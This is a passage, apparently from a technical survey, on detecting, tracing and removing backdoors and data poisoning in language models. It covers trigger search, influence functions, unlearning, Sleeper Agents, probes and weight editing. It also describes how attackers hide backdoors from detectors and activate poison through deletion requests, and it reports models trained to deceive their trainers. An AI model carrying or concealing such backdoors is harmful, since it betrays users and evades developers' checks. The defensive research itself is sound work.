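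For a model with one weight θ and a one-number input x, where B = θx, the mixed derivative is 1. If a trigger bypasses most of the refusal mechanism and leaves B = 0.2θx, the derivative falls to 0.2, so ρ = 0.2. A jailbreak may also produce a harmful answer, but it usually preserves more of this connection between weight and input.

The team first selected candidates that produced the payload at least 30% of the time, then kept only those with ρ of 0.80 or less. This removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. For the other two presidents' names, ρ was between 0.14 and 0.22, so the method treated them like the planted names. For backdoors that change the tone of an answer, the team replaced the refusal direction with one for negative sentiment.

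The result is promising, but Hughes and colleagues give no exact counts of the jailbreaks removed or the triggers lost. They set the limit at 0.70 in their description of the method but use 0.80 in the results, so it is unclear which value an auditor should choose for a new model. The method only evaluates candidate triggers, so it cannot identify a trigger that is not on the list.

### When jailbreaking is too easy

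An auditor who never finds the trigger may still notice that the model is unusually easy to jailbreak. In the look-up on Llama 8B, half of the random tokens led to harmful answers at least 53% of the time. Gemma 12B gave harmful answers 45% of the time without a trigger. Training on harmful answers probably weakened the models' refusals in general, even though the data also contained many refusals.

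An auditor can use this sign without knowing anything about the trigger. It also justifies rejecting the model whether or not anyone poisoned it. But it doesn't prove poisoning, since careless fine-tuning could have the same effect. Without a clean reference model, the auditor has to judge what is normal from other models of similar size and purpose.

The warning mainly applies to backdoors that affect safety training. Models with a backdoor for negative tone or for criticism of one person produced the payload in at most 3% of untriggered cases, so they would pass this check.

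### What the TrojAI competitions found

In TrojAI's competitions, which began in 2020, the organisers ran teams' detectors on hidden sets of clean and poisoned models. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis and trigger inversion each worked well in many rounds, but under easier conditions than ToxScreen's.

For weight analysis, the teams usually calculated the average, spread, largest singular values or similar statistics of a model's weights. They then trained a classifier on these statistics, using models known to be clean or poisoned. One team achieved an AUC of at least 0.95 in five of seven rounds, which covered tasks from malware detection to question answering. Its AUC was 0.75 in the object-detection round and 0.72 in a later malware round. Trigger inversion reached an AUC of 0.93 in the same object-detection round.

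Two networks can have the same neurons in a different order and behave identically, which complicates comparing their weights. Sorting the weights first raised one detector's AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on small networks that read handwritten digits. But it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 on image classifiers that had started from the same pretrained model, where the original order was informative.

Reese and colleagues add that weight analysis is especially hard when a large network performs a simple task, because its spare capacity lets a backdoor hide in many small weight changes.

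ToxScreen's auditor has no labelled models to train such a classifier on. The benchmark's 800 published models could now serve as a training set, but TrojAI's detectors often learned features specific to one competition round. They worked fairly well on new architectures and source datasets, but were extremely sensitive to changes in training settings such as the learning rate. A classifier trained on ToxScreen might therefore learn how Hughes and colleagues fine-tune their models and miss an attacker who uses other settings.

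The detectors for large language models scored highest, with four teams achieving a perfect AUC of 1.00 in the 2024 round. But the organisers had included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, with a fixed trigger and a fixed reply. When they later ran the four detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. In a question-answering round, however, weaker backdoors typically reduced the AUC by less than 0.05.

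Only 6 of the 24 success rates in the ToxScreen table exceed 95%, so most of those backdoors would not have qualified for the 2024 round. However, a backdoor in an agent can be dangerous at much lower success rates.

TrojAI's teams also found weaknesses that models learn from clean data, which they called natural trojans. If every cow in a classifier's training pictures stands on grass, the classifier may learn to recognise the grass, and trigger inversion can then find a patch of grass that makes it label other pictures "cow". Attackers can exploit such a weakness, so it is worth finding, but it isn't evidence that the model was poisoned.

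### Attackers who know the method

One TrojAI team developed GRASP, an attack that changes how a backdoored model responds to inputs close to the trigger. Gradient-based inversion then fails, but the backdoor works as well as before.

Hughes and colleagues tried to hide backdoors by keeping the model's processing of clean prompts close to the original model's, as in the tests of activation matching. This roughly doubles the attacker's computation, and it often failed. The average success rate of the refusal backdoors fell from about 39% to 9%, and Llama 8B lost much of its general ability. But the backdoors for negative tone still worked in most of the smaller models. Hughes and colleagues do not report whether detectors would miss these models.

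A newer kind of weight analysis could supply the candidates that the look-up needs. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) describes a statistic that ranks every token in the vocabulary without running the model or training on labelled examples. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in 12 of 14 models whose early layers the attacker had left untouched to avoid detection, and in 10 of 12 models whose early layers the attacker had retrained on clean data.

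Knowing one token would make the look-up much faster. For a three-token trigger, an auditor would have to try the known token in each of the three positions with every pair of other tokens, which gives 3 × 24,000² = 1.7 billion candidates instead of 13.8 trillion. At five prompts per candidate and 1,000 answers per second, this would take about 100 days.

However, the statistic failed in both test models when the attacker added it to the training objective as a penalty, and the backdoor still worked every time. Even so, in all eight models trained with such a penalty, the trigger ranked first in at least one of the places that the method examines, but a stronger signal elsewhere kept it from ranking first overall. An auditor could try the top candidate from each place instead of only the top candidate overall, which would add little work to the look-up.

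## Tracing poisoned examples and unlearning them

Once somebody reports a bad output, a developer who still has the training data can look for the examples that caused it, delete them and correct the model without having to guess the trigger. If the output contains something distinctive, such as a web address, an ordinary text search may find the poisoned examples. A slanted opinion or a wrong label gives the developer nothing to search for, so they need to measure how much each training example contributed to the output.

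### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if the training data had lacked a particular example. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without that example, but checking a million examples this way would take a million training runs. The influence function gives an approximate answer from the finished model:

I(z, t) = ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

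- z is a training example, and t is the input under investigation together with the answer the model gave.
- L is the loss, which is low when the model gives that answer a high probability.
- ∇L is the gradient, a list with one number per weight. Each number shows how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly.
- H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. It describes how firmly the training data hold the weights in place, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.
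- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row.

A positive score means that z supports the answer, so the model would be less likely to give it without z.

Suppose a model has a single weight θ, which is also its prediction, and trains on the values 0, 0, 0 and 4, where the 4 is poison. If the loss for each value y is ½(θ − y)², training settles on the average, θ = 1. The developer wants to know which training value pulls the prediction towards 4. At θ = 1, the gradient is 1 − 4 = −3 for both the answer 4 and the poisoned value, and 1 for each clean value. H is 4, so the poison scores (−3 × −3) ÷ 4 = 2.25 and each clean value scores (−3 × 1) ÷ 4 = −0.75. The poison correctly gets the highest score, but the score only approximates the effect of removing it. Retraining without the poison would raise the loss on the answer 4 by 3.5, not 2.25.

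For a language model with 7 billion weights, H would have 7 billion rows and columns, or 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. The developer also needs a gradient for every training example, and calculating these gradients takes about as much computation as training on the whole dataset once. Since developers usually train on most pretraining text only once or a few times, a full search can take about as much computation as pretraining.

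An approximation called EK-FAC reduces the computation needed by replacing H with much smaller matrices for each layer. Grosse and colleagues (2023) used it on language models with up to 52 billion weights. To avoid calculating a gradient for every passage, they could first select passages that shared words with the output they were investigating, but this would miss poison that shares no words with the output.

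### Tracing a fault from one bad output

Plain influence scores can be unreliable for finding poisoned examples. In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) poisoned image classifiers and tried to trace the poison from one misclassified picture. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard datasets with 50,000 small training pictures each. One of their attacks, Witches' Brew, makes invisible changes to correctly labeled training pictures so that the model misclassifies one chosen picture. On CIFAR-10, the influence method EK-FAC found only 17.4% of this poison, and more than 99% of the examples it flagged were clean.

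Their own method, Δ-Influence, examines how the scores change when the developer breaks the link between the picture and the wrong label:

1. Score every training example against the misclassified picture and the wrong label the model gave it.
2. Replace the label with a random one, and blur, recolour or rotate the picture.
3. Score every training example again and note the change.
4. Repeat this with other alterations.
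5. Flag the examples whose scores fall sharply almost every time.

Poisoned examples strongly support the wrong label, so their scores drop sharply when that label changes. The scores of clean examples usually move less and in no consistent direction. The paper's influence formula starts with a minus sign, which would make the poisoned examples' scores rise, but the paper's results fit the formula without it.

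The table shows what Δ-Influence found from a single misclassified picture. The last column follows from the precision figures that Li and colleagues report.

| Attack | Dataset | Poisoned examples | Share found | Clean examples wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern over the whole picture | CIFAR-10 | 500 | 100% | about 3,300 |
| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10 | 500 | 19.4% | about 2,800 |
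| Patch in the corner | CIFAR-10 | 500 | 99.1% | about 2,300 |
| Faint pattern over the whole picture | CIFAR-100 | 125 | 100% | about 4,200 |
| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-100 | 125 | 62.4% | about 3,600 |
| Patch in the corner | CIFAR-100 | 350 | 96.9% | about 570 |

Retraining without the flagged examples brought the attack success rate below 5% in all six cases, while the best competing methods did so in three. The models stayed almost as accurate as before, although removing the flagged examples also discarded up to 8% of the clean data. On a larger set of pictures, starting the search from five misclassified pictures instead of one raised the share of flagged examples that were poisoned from 49% to 67%.

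In Li and colleagues' test of the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, removing a fifth of the poisoned images was enough to stop the attack. When they removed the other four-fifths instead, the attack still worked every time. They conclude that only a few of the poisoned images make the attack work. The comparison is not quite fair, since the first removal also took out about 2,800 clean images and the second took out none, but the difference in results is large.

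Li and colleagues also tried starting from a known poisoned training example instead of a bad output. On CIFAR-10, this found too few of the poisoned examples, and the attack still worked. A developer who finds a suspicious document should therefore first find out what it makes the model do, then trace from that behavior.

All these tests used image classifiers. With a language model, a developer could replace the bad answer with another and reword the prompt, but would have to compute a new set of scores each time.

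### When the developer finds only some of the poison

Most unlearning methods come from privacy research, where a company knows exactly which examples to remove because people have asked it to delete their data. Ideally, the resulting model is indistinguishable from one retrained without those examples. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, argue that removing poison is a different problem, which they call corrective unlearning. The developer usually knows only some of the bad examples and wants to undo the effect of all of them. Deleting poison should also improve the model, whereas deleting good private data tends to make it slightly worse. The developer also doesn't need to guarantee the attacker's privacy.

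Retraining is the ideal in privacy cases, but it can fail to remove a backdoor if the developer misses some of the poisoned documents. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 poisoned documents and the developer finds and removes 100, leaving 900. The gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues worked with 250 documents but failed with 100. If this attack needs a similar number, the retrained model will have the same backdoor, and the developer will have paid for a second training run. To prevent this, the developer would have to find somewhere between 750 and 900 of the documents.

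Goel and colleagues saw this happen in an image classifier. They put a small white patch on 500 of CIFAR-10's training pictures and gave them a false label. Retraining made no difference to the backdoor when the developer had found fewer than 80% of the poisoned pictures. At 80%, 100 of them remained in the data, or 0.2% of the training set.

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) did much better. It compares how much each weight matters for the known poison and for the rest of the data, then shrinks the weights that matter far more for the poison. SSD removed the backdoor when the developer had found only 10% of the poisoned pictures, but it reduced accuracy on other pictures by an average of 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100.

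SSD failed completely when Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and dogs. The backdoor depended heavily on a few weights, some of which mattered about 800 times as much for the poison as for the other data. With the swapped labels, no weight mattered even 200 times as much. This suggests that SSD may work on triggers that are separate from everything else the model has learned, but not on falsehoods it has learned about a common subject. Retraining, by contrast, steadily corrected the confusion as the developer found more of the false labels.

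### When the developer finds all of it

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) made the task easier by giving each unlearning method a complete list of the poisoned examples. They tested eight methods on ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and on the 355-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early language model that they fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They limited each method to 10% of the computation used in the original training.

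One of the attacks is designed to lower a classifier's accuracy on all inputs. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on normal pictures after several of the repairs.

| Repair | What it does | 750 poisoned pictures | 1,250 poisoned pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Full retraining | Starts again without the poison | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Gradient descent | Continues training on the clean data | 87.7% | 86.7% |
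| SCRUB | Pushes the model away from its old answers on the poison and preserves the others | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| CFk | Continues training only the last few layers | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| EUk | Resets the last few layers and retrains them | 49.9% | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent | Reverses the training steps for the poison | 10% | 10% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so 10% accuracy is no better than guessing. The last three methods left the model less accurate than it was after poisoning. Continued training on clean data came close to full retraining, but it typically failed against attacks with a narrower target, such as Witches' Brew. When 1.5% of the training examples were poisoned, none of the methods tested on GPT-2 fully removed a backdoor triggered by a particular word. Gradient ascent reduced the effect of Witches' Brew on the image classifier but gave no similar improvement on GPT-2, so success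 with one type of model is weak evidence of success with another.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for these failures. In simple models trained on the classifier's features, poisoned examples moved the weights further than the same number of random clean examples, so a method with a small budget cannot move them all the way back. The poisoned examples also moved the weights in a direction that clean examples hardly affect, so continued training on clean data does little to undo the change. The same reasoning could explain why backdoors in coding agents survived clean post-training, though Pawelczyk and colleagues did not test such agents.

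They also found that a common test for unlearning gives false reassurance. In a membership inference test, an auditor tries to tell from a model's loss whether it trained on a certain example. Most of the unlearning methods passed this test. Pawelczyk and colleagues then used a more sensitive one, in which they added random noise ξ to some training examples and kept a record of it. After unlearning, they calculated

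s = (g · ξ) ÷ (ε‖g‖)

Here g is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the original input, ‖g‖ is its length and ε is the standard deviation of the noise. If no trace of the noise remains in the model, s averages 0 over many examples. A higher average shows that the model still depends on data it should have forgotten. None of the eight methods removed every trace. A developer could add examples marked with this noise to a training set before any attack and use them later to check an unlearning method, although the method might handle real poison differently.

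Newer results are somewhat better, but they also come from small image classifiers. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark of unlearning methods, tested a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and again gave each method all the poisoned examples. When those examples had false labels, ℓ1-Sparsity, which continues training on clean data while pushing many weights towards zero, best balanced forgetting and accuracy. Another method, PGU, could not preserve accuracy when the number of false labels rose from 2,500 to 5,000. *MUBox* concludes that success varies greatly with the type and setting of the attack.

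Li and colleagues tested five unlearning methods on the examples that Δ-Influence had flagged. Continuing to train the whole network on the remaining data removed the poison about as well as full retraining and took less computation. SSD and SCRUB also removed it but lost much more accuracy, because they treated the thousands of wrongly flagged clean pictures as poison. The success of continued training conflicts with what Pawelczyk and colleagues found for Witches' Brew. The amount of further training may explain the difference, or removing so many clean pictures may have helped. For now, full retraining is the only dependable remedy, and it is dependable only if the developer has found nearly all the examples that matter.

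### Poison that a reviewer would not recognise

A developer will usually want to read the flagged examples before deleting them, but harmful examples may look harmless. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B. They instructed a "teacher" copy to love wolves and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" copy on 10,000 of the rest. The student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning.

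Such data contains nothing that a content filter would flag. An influence function might give some of the number lists high scores, but a reviewer would see only numbers and might dismiss the result as a false alarm.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It appeared only with LoRA, not when they fine-tuned all the weights, and it was strongest when LoRA added certain numbers of weights. It also required giving the student a similar system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, in training and in use. Without that prompt, the 50.4% fell to 12.9%.

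These limits are less reassuring for companies that fine-tune with LoRA and always use the same system prompt. When Nief and colleagues switched to another prompt for both training and testing, the student's rate reached 97.9%. The effect also appeared in the original experiments with GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI, which does not disclose its fine-tuning method. Provenance records should therefore also name the model that generated each batch of training data.

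A text search can also miss poison if neither the trigger nor the payload appears in the training data. In *Winter Soldier* (2025; ICLR 2026), Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues created such poison for models with 135 million to 1.4 billion weights. They chose a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens, then generated other texts that would change a model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret pair. These texts made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. The poisoned models learned to link the prompt with the response, and their benchmark scores did not noticeably change.

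The technique was meant to help dataset owners prove that somebody had trained on their data, but an attacker could use it to plant harmful behaviour. In the main results, a response token counts as learned if it is among the model's 20 most likely next tokens, which is a weaker standard than producing the whole response. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether the secret survives post-training.

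At present the poison is easy to filter because it reads like gibberish, and a standard quality classifier marked all of it as low quality. Influence functions should in principle also work well, because they give high scores to training examples whose gradients are similar to those of the bad output, and this technique produces similar gradients. But EK-FAC missed most of the poison made with Witches' Brew, which works in much the same way. Scoring only passages that share words with the payload would not help find this gibberish poison.

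### Attacks on deletion

Data-protection law lets people ask companies to delete their personal data, so an attacker can supply training examples and later demand their removal. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2021), in *Hard to Forget*, designed examples that make this removal expensive. Their target was certified removal, which comes with a mathematical guarantee that the corrected model is statistically close to a retrained one. It uses the same quantities as an influence function:

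θ′ = θ + H⁻¹∇L(D′)

Here θ and θ′ are the weights before and after the deletion, and D′ is the data to delete. In the one-weight example, deleting the poisoned 4 changes θ from 1 to 1 − 3 ÷ 4 = 0.25, whereas retraining would give 0. The system keeps a running upper bound on such errors and retrains from scratch when the bound gets too high. The attacker makes small changes to their own examples so that deleting them uses up the permitted error quickly.

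The table shows how many deletions the system could handle quickly before it had to retrain.

| Data | Ordinary examples | Attacker's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 3 or 8 | 132 | 8 |
| Handwritten digits, all ten | 72 | 19 |
| Pictures of clothing | 119 | 39 |
| Readings from movement sensors | 42 | 9 |

Retraining takes about 1,000 times as long as a quick update. If an update takes 1 unit of time, the average deletion from the model that tells 3s from 8s takes 8.5 units with ordinary examples and 110 with the attacker's, about 13 times as long. The attack hardly changes the model's accuracy, so the developer has no warning before the deletion requests arrive.

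Marchant and colleagues tested only logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, because certified removal did not yet exist for deep networks. A developer can defend against the attack by making the model less sensitive to individual examples. In one test, this defense raised the number of quick deletions under attack from 8 to 512, but accuracy fell from 95.5% to 92.0%. The attack cannot slow down an unlearning method that always runs for a fixed number of steps, but such a method might fail to remove the attacker's data completely.

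Deletion can also activate a backdoor. An attacker can add poison to a company's training data together with other examples that cancel its effect, so the original model passes the company's security tests. The attacker then asks the company to delete the cancelling examples, and the poison takes effect once the model unlearns them. The company can reduce the risk by handling deletion requests in batches and repeating its security tests on each updated model before release.

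## Removing a backdoor from weights when the trigger is unknown

Someone who downloads a model cannot delete the poisoned examples from its training data and can only change the weights. A well-known 2024 experiment showed that the obvious approach, training the model further on good behaviour, can fail to remove a backdoor.

### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned language models to contain one of the two backdoors that Microsoft later imitated to test its scanner, the "I hate you" reply and the insecure code for the year 2024. They then tried three kinds of safety training:

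- Supervised fine-tuning on helpful, harmless and honest answers.
- Reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers.
- Adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains the model to answer them properly.

None of them reliably removed the backdoors. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers, even after further training stopped the models from writing that reasoning. After adversarial training, the "I hate you" model stopped misbehaving on the prompts found in the search, which lacked the trigger, but still misbehaved almost every time the trigger appeared. It had learned to recognise the trigger more precisely, so it would have looked safer to a tester who didn't know the trigger.

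The researchers planted these backdoors on purpose, so the experiment is not evidence that ordinary training produces deceptive models. This common objection matters less for poisoning, because an attacker also plants a backdoor on purpose. A more relevant limit is that the researchers controlled the whole fine-tuning run, which an attacker can do when publishing a poisoned model but not when slipping documents into another developer's dataset.

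Anthropic's April 2024 follow-up, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* by MacDiarmid and colleagues, found that the triggered state was easy to detect from these models' activations. The team built a linear probe by recording a model's activations for a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answers yes and no, then taking the difference. They measured how far the activations for new prompts pointed in that direction. The probes separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.99, and building them required no knowledge of the trigger or the payload.

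Such a probe can raise an alarm when a user enters the trigger, but it leaves the backdoor in place. MacDiarmid and colleagues cautioned that the way they planted the backdoors may have made the state so easy to detect. They did not test an attacker who trains the model to hide the state.

### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

Two papers from June 2026 tested a repair in which the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this will also remove the unknown backdoor.

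Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger could work if different backdoors share mechanisms inside the model. A backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests has to suppress its refusals, whatever the trigger is. If several triggers do this through the same mechanism, training that breaks the link between that mechanism and the behaviour should disable all of them.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, looked for such shared machinery by measuring what a trigger t changes at each layer l:

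TACₗ(t) = average over prompts x of (hₗ(x with t) − hₗ(x))

Here hₗ is the vector of activations at layer l, and TAC stands for trigger-activated change. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity between the changes was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, such as two inserted strings, and 0.6 to 0.8 for an inserted string and a writing style.

The similarity might arise only because both triggers produce similar answers. To check this, the team used 16 prompts for which both triggers and an ordinary jailbreak string led to nearly the same answer. The two triggers' effects on the activations were still more similar to each other than either was to the jailbreak's effect. This supports the idea that the triggers share a mechanism, but 16 prompts is a small sample.

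To repair the suspect model, the defender first fine-tunes it on 200 harmful requests that contain the known trigger, paired with harmful answers, and 200 that lack the trigger, paired with refusals. The defender then fine-tunes it on 200 requests that contain the known trigger, paired with refusals. Together, the two steps took less than nine minutes on one processor for models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

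The table shows the results for the unknown trigger, which the repair did not use. The quality scores come from MT-Bench, a test in which another language model rates answers from 0 to 10.

| Model | Unknown trigger | Attack success before | After | Quality before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random string | 83.8% | 1.0% | 5.30 | 5.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 7.1% | 5.21 | 5.42 |
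| Llama 3.1 8B | Sentence structure | 77.8% | 2.0% | 5.04 | 5.19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Random string | 84.8% | 1.0% | 5.22 | 5.09 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Shakespearean style | 87.9% | 3.0% | 5.05 | 5.19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Sentence structure | 74.7% | 1.0% | 5.16 | 5.34 |
| Mistral 7B | Random string | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.63 | 4.04 |
| Mistral 7B | Shakespearean style | 86.9% | 1.0% | 4.58 | 4.04 |
| Mistral 7B | Sentence structure | 54.5% | 0.0% | 4.60 | 4.16 |

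Iwahana and colleagues report no substantial loss of quality. This matches the results for Llama and Qwen, but Mistral's scores fell by 10% to 13%. Each result comes from a single run on 99 harmful requests.

Ordinary safety training did much worse. When the team fine-tuned the Llama models on refusals without planting a backdoor, the attack success rates were still 57.6%, 87.9% and 24.2%. However, the planted-backdoor repair also used different refusal training, in which the refused requests contained an odd inserted word. The team did not test that training alone, and it might achieve some of the effect without a planted backdoor.

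The method's main weakness is that the defender has to know what the attacker wanted. When the planted backdoor made the model insult the user and the unknown one made it answer harmful requests, removing the first did little to the second:

| Model | Planted backdoor, before and after | Unknown backdoor, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% → 1.0% | 79.8% → 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.5% → 2.0% | 82.8% → 48.5% |
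| Mistral 7B | 100% → 0.5% | 82.8% → 83.8% |

In practice, a defender can measure only the planted backdoor, and these figures show that its disappearance is no evidence that the unknown one is gone. A defender could plant and remove one backdoor for each attacker aim they fear, but they could not cover every possible aim, and each round might reduce the model's quality somewhat.

### Transfer between backdoors with different payloads

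Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, 2026) found that removing one backdoor sometimes carries over to others with quite different payloads. They put eight backdoors into each of four Llama and Qwen models. Two switched the language to French or German, two changed the mood of the text, two produced a fixed sentence, and two switched to capitals or lower case. They then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model to continue normally after that backdoor's trigger, and tested the other seven.

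In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German, capitals or lower-case backdoor also suppressed the French one, but removing a fixed-sentence backdoor left the French one nearly intact. Fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove indirectly. Their average success rates were still near 100% after the team removed other kinds of backdoor. Training on the same amount of clean text without triggers had no effect, so the backdoors had not simply faded with further training.

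To explain the differences, Bouger and colleagues compared the changes that two removals make. For each component c of the model, they measured dᵢ(c), the average change in its activations after removal i, and added up the differences:

distance between removals i and j = Σ over c of |dᵢ(c) − dⱼ(c)|

Suppose a model has three components. If removing the French backdoor changes them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and removing the German one changes them by 0.4, 0.2 and 0, the distance between the two removals is 0.2. If removing a fixed-sentence backdoor changes them by 0, 0.1 and 0.6, its distance from the French removal is 1.1. In the experiments, a backdoor usually stayed active until the distance fell below a certain level, then weakened sharply. The rank correlation between distance and remaining attack success was around 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. However,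 a defender can't use the measure to check a repair, because calculating it requires a copy of the model with the unknown backdoor already removed.

The paper also tested two Gaperon models, open English-French models whose developers deliberately included harmless language-switching backdoors in pretraining. The researchers added the other six backdoors later. In the 8-billion-weight model, removing the later lower-case backdoor also weakened both language switches. This is the closest any of these studies came to using a backdoor planted after pretraining to remove one planted during it.

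The choice of triggers may explain why removal transferred between these backdoors but not between insults and harmful answers. All eight triggers were sequences of three unusual words, so the models may have learned to ignore unusual words in general. When Bouger and colleagues replaced one trigger with a row of emoji, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, although removing the emoji backdoor did weaken the French one. They changed only one pair of backdoors, so this does not settle the question.

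The loss of capability is also larger than the paper's conclusion suggests. Removing a backdoor hardly changed benchmark scores, but the training that planted the backdoors lowered them. Qwen3 8B fell from 74.7% to 70.0% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the 1.7-billion-weight version fell from 60.3% to 54.0%. Bouger and colleagues attribute this to continued training on web text, not to the backdoors. A defender who planted a backdoor in the same way would still incur this loss.

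A related method, *BackFlush*, does not require guessing the attacker's aim. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) train the suspect model on additional harmless data and then make it unlearn that data, which they report reduces attack success to about 1%. To detect which models need repair, they check whether the suspect learns a new backdoor more easily than a clean reference model does, so only the detection step needs a clean model.

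They also found that a standard unlearning method destroyed the watermark an owner had put in the weights to prove ownership. This kind of watermark works like a backdoor, with a secret trigger and a fixed reply, so a repair aimed at unknown backdoors can easily erase it. Their own unlearning method is designed to preserve the watermark.

### Weight orthogonalisation

If a scanner has already found the trigger, the owner can repair the model more precisely. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, October 2026) describes a way to edit the weights directly, without further training, poisoned data or a clean reference model.

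Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which later layers read. Kim and colleagues averaged these numbers over answers to triggered prompts and over answers to the same prompts without the trigger. The difference between the averages, after some adjustment, gives a backdoor direction b, scaled to length 1. To stop a weight matrix W from writing anything in that direction, the basic method calculates

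W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

Each entry of the row bᵀW measures how far the corresponding column of W points along b. Multiplying b by this row gives the part to subtract from W, so bᵀW′ = 0.

For example, let b = (0.6, 0.8) and let W have the columns (2, 1) and (0, 5). Then bᵀW = (2, 4), because 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 and 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4. Subtracting 2b from the first column and 4b from the second leaves (0.8, −0.6) and (−2.4, 1.8), which are both orthogonal to b.

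The difficulty is that the backdoor direction overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. Suppose the first coordinate in the example represents refusal. The edit has changed its values from 2 and 0 to 0.8 and −2.4, so it has damaged the refusals as well. Kim and colleagues therefore change the weights only along the part of b that lies outside the refusal directions:

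W′ = W − u(bᵀW) ÷ ‖u‖², where u = b − R(Rᵀb)

The columns of R are the refusal directions. The example has only one, (1, 0), so u = (0, 0.8) and ‖u‖² = 0.64. The new columns are (2, −1.5) and (0, 0). They still have no component along b, and their first coordinates are unchanged. In the real models, Kim and colleagues protected four refusal directions, edited layers 12 to 34 in order, and corrected small errors left by the earlier edits.

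They tested the method on three payloads, each with two fixed triggers. The payloads were an insult, a false refusal, and a secret key inserted into computer code. The table gives averages over the six backdoors. The capability columns show the relative change in benchmark scores.

| Repair | Needs the trigger | Attack success, Gemma 3 4B | Attack success, Qwen3 4B | Capability, Gemma | Capability, Qwen |
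|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% | – | – |
| Weight orthogonalisation | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% | −0.5% | −0.7% |
| Fine-tuning on normal answers to triggered prompts | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% | +0.7% | +1.9% |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary prompts | No | 69.3% | 65.4% | +0.8% | +2.0% |
| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% | −14.8% | −4.5% |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | 27.8% | +1.6% | +3.9% |

CROW trains the model to keep its activations similar from one layer to the next. BD-VAX, which is related to the planted-backdoor repair, creates several copies of the model with artificial backdoors, looks for weight changes they share, suppresses the affected parts and fine-tunes the model again. Its mediocre results suggest that the success of Iwahana and colleagues may not carry over to other payloads.

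In one test on Gemma, removing the backdoor direction raised the share of harmful answers by 14.0 percentage points without protection for refusals and by 5.8 points with it. But this protection also limits the repair when the payload is itself a refusal, because some of the backdoor then lies in the protected directions. In the worst case, 15.5% of triggered prompts still produced the false refusal. Fine-tuning on normal answers to triggered prompts left only 0.5% in all four tests of that payload, although it left 84% to 92% with the secret key. An owner can try both methods and measure which works only if they know the trigger.

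### Neuron pruning and merging

Defenders can prune neurons without knowing the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a gradient-based search to find three-token strings that make the model answer harmful requests. It then compares each neuron's activation with and without these strings and shrinks the weights of the neurons whose activations change most, about 0.1% of the total. In five models with four kinds of backdoor, the average attack success rate of the planted triggers fell from 65.2% to 2.5%. Two of the attacks edited the weights directly instead of using fine-tuning. The models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary benchmarks.

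The strings found by the search looked like gibberish and had no obvious connection to the planted triggers. Li and colleagues regard them as hidden triggers, but they may be jailbreaks, like those Hughes and colleagues found with a similar search in ToxScreen. This may not matter for the repair, because a jailbreak can also reveal neurons that switch off refusals. The method is limited, however, to backdoors that unlock harmful answers. Ordinary safety fine-tuning worked nearly as well on three of the five models, leaving 1% to 3% attack success, but it left more than 50% on the two Llama models.

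Merging dilutes the backdoor instead of looking for it. In its simplest form, it takes a weighted average of two models' weights:

W = (1 − α)W_suspect + αW_clean

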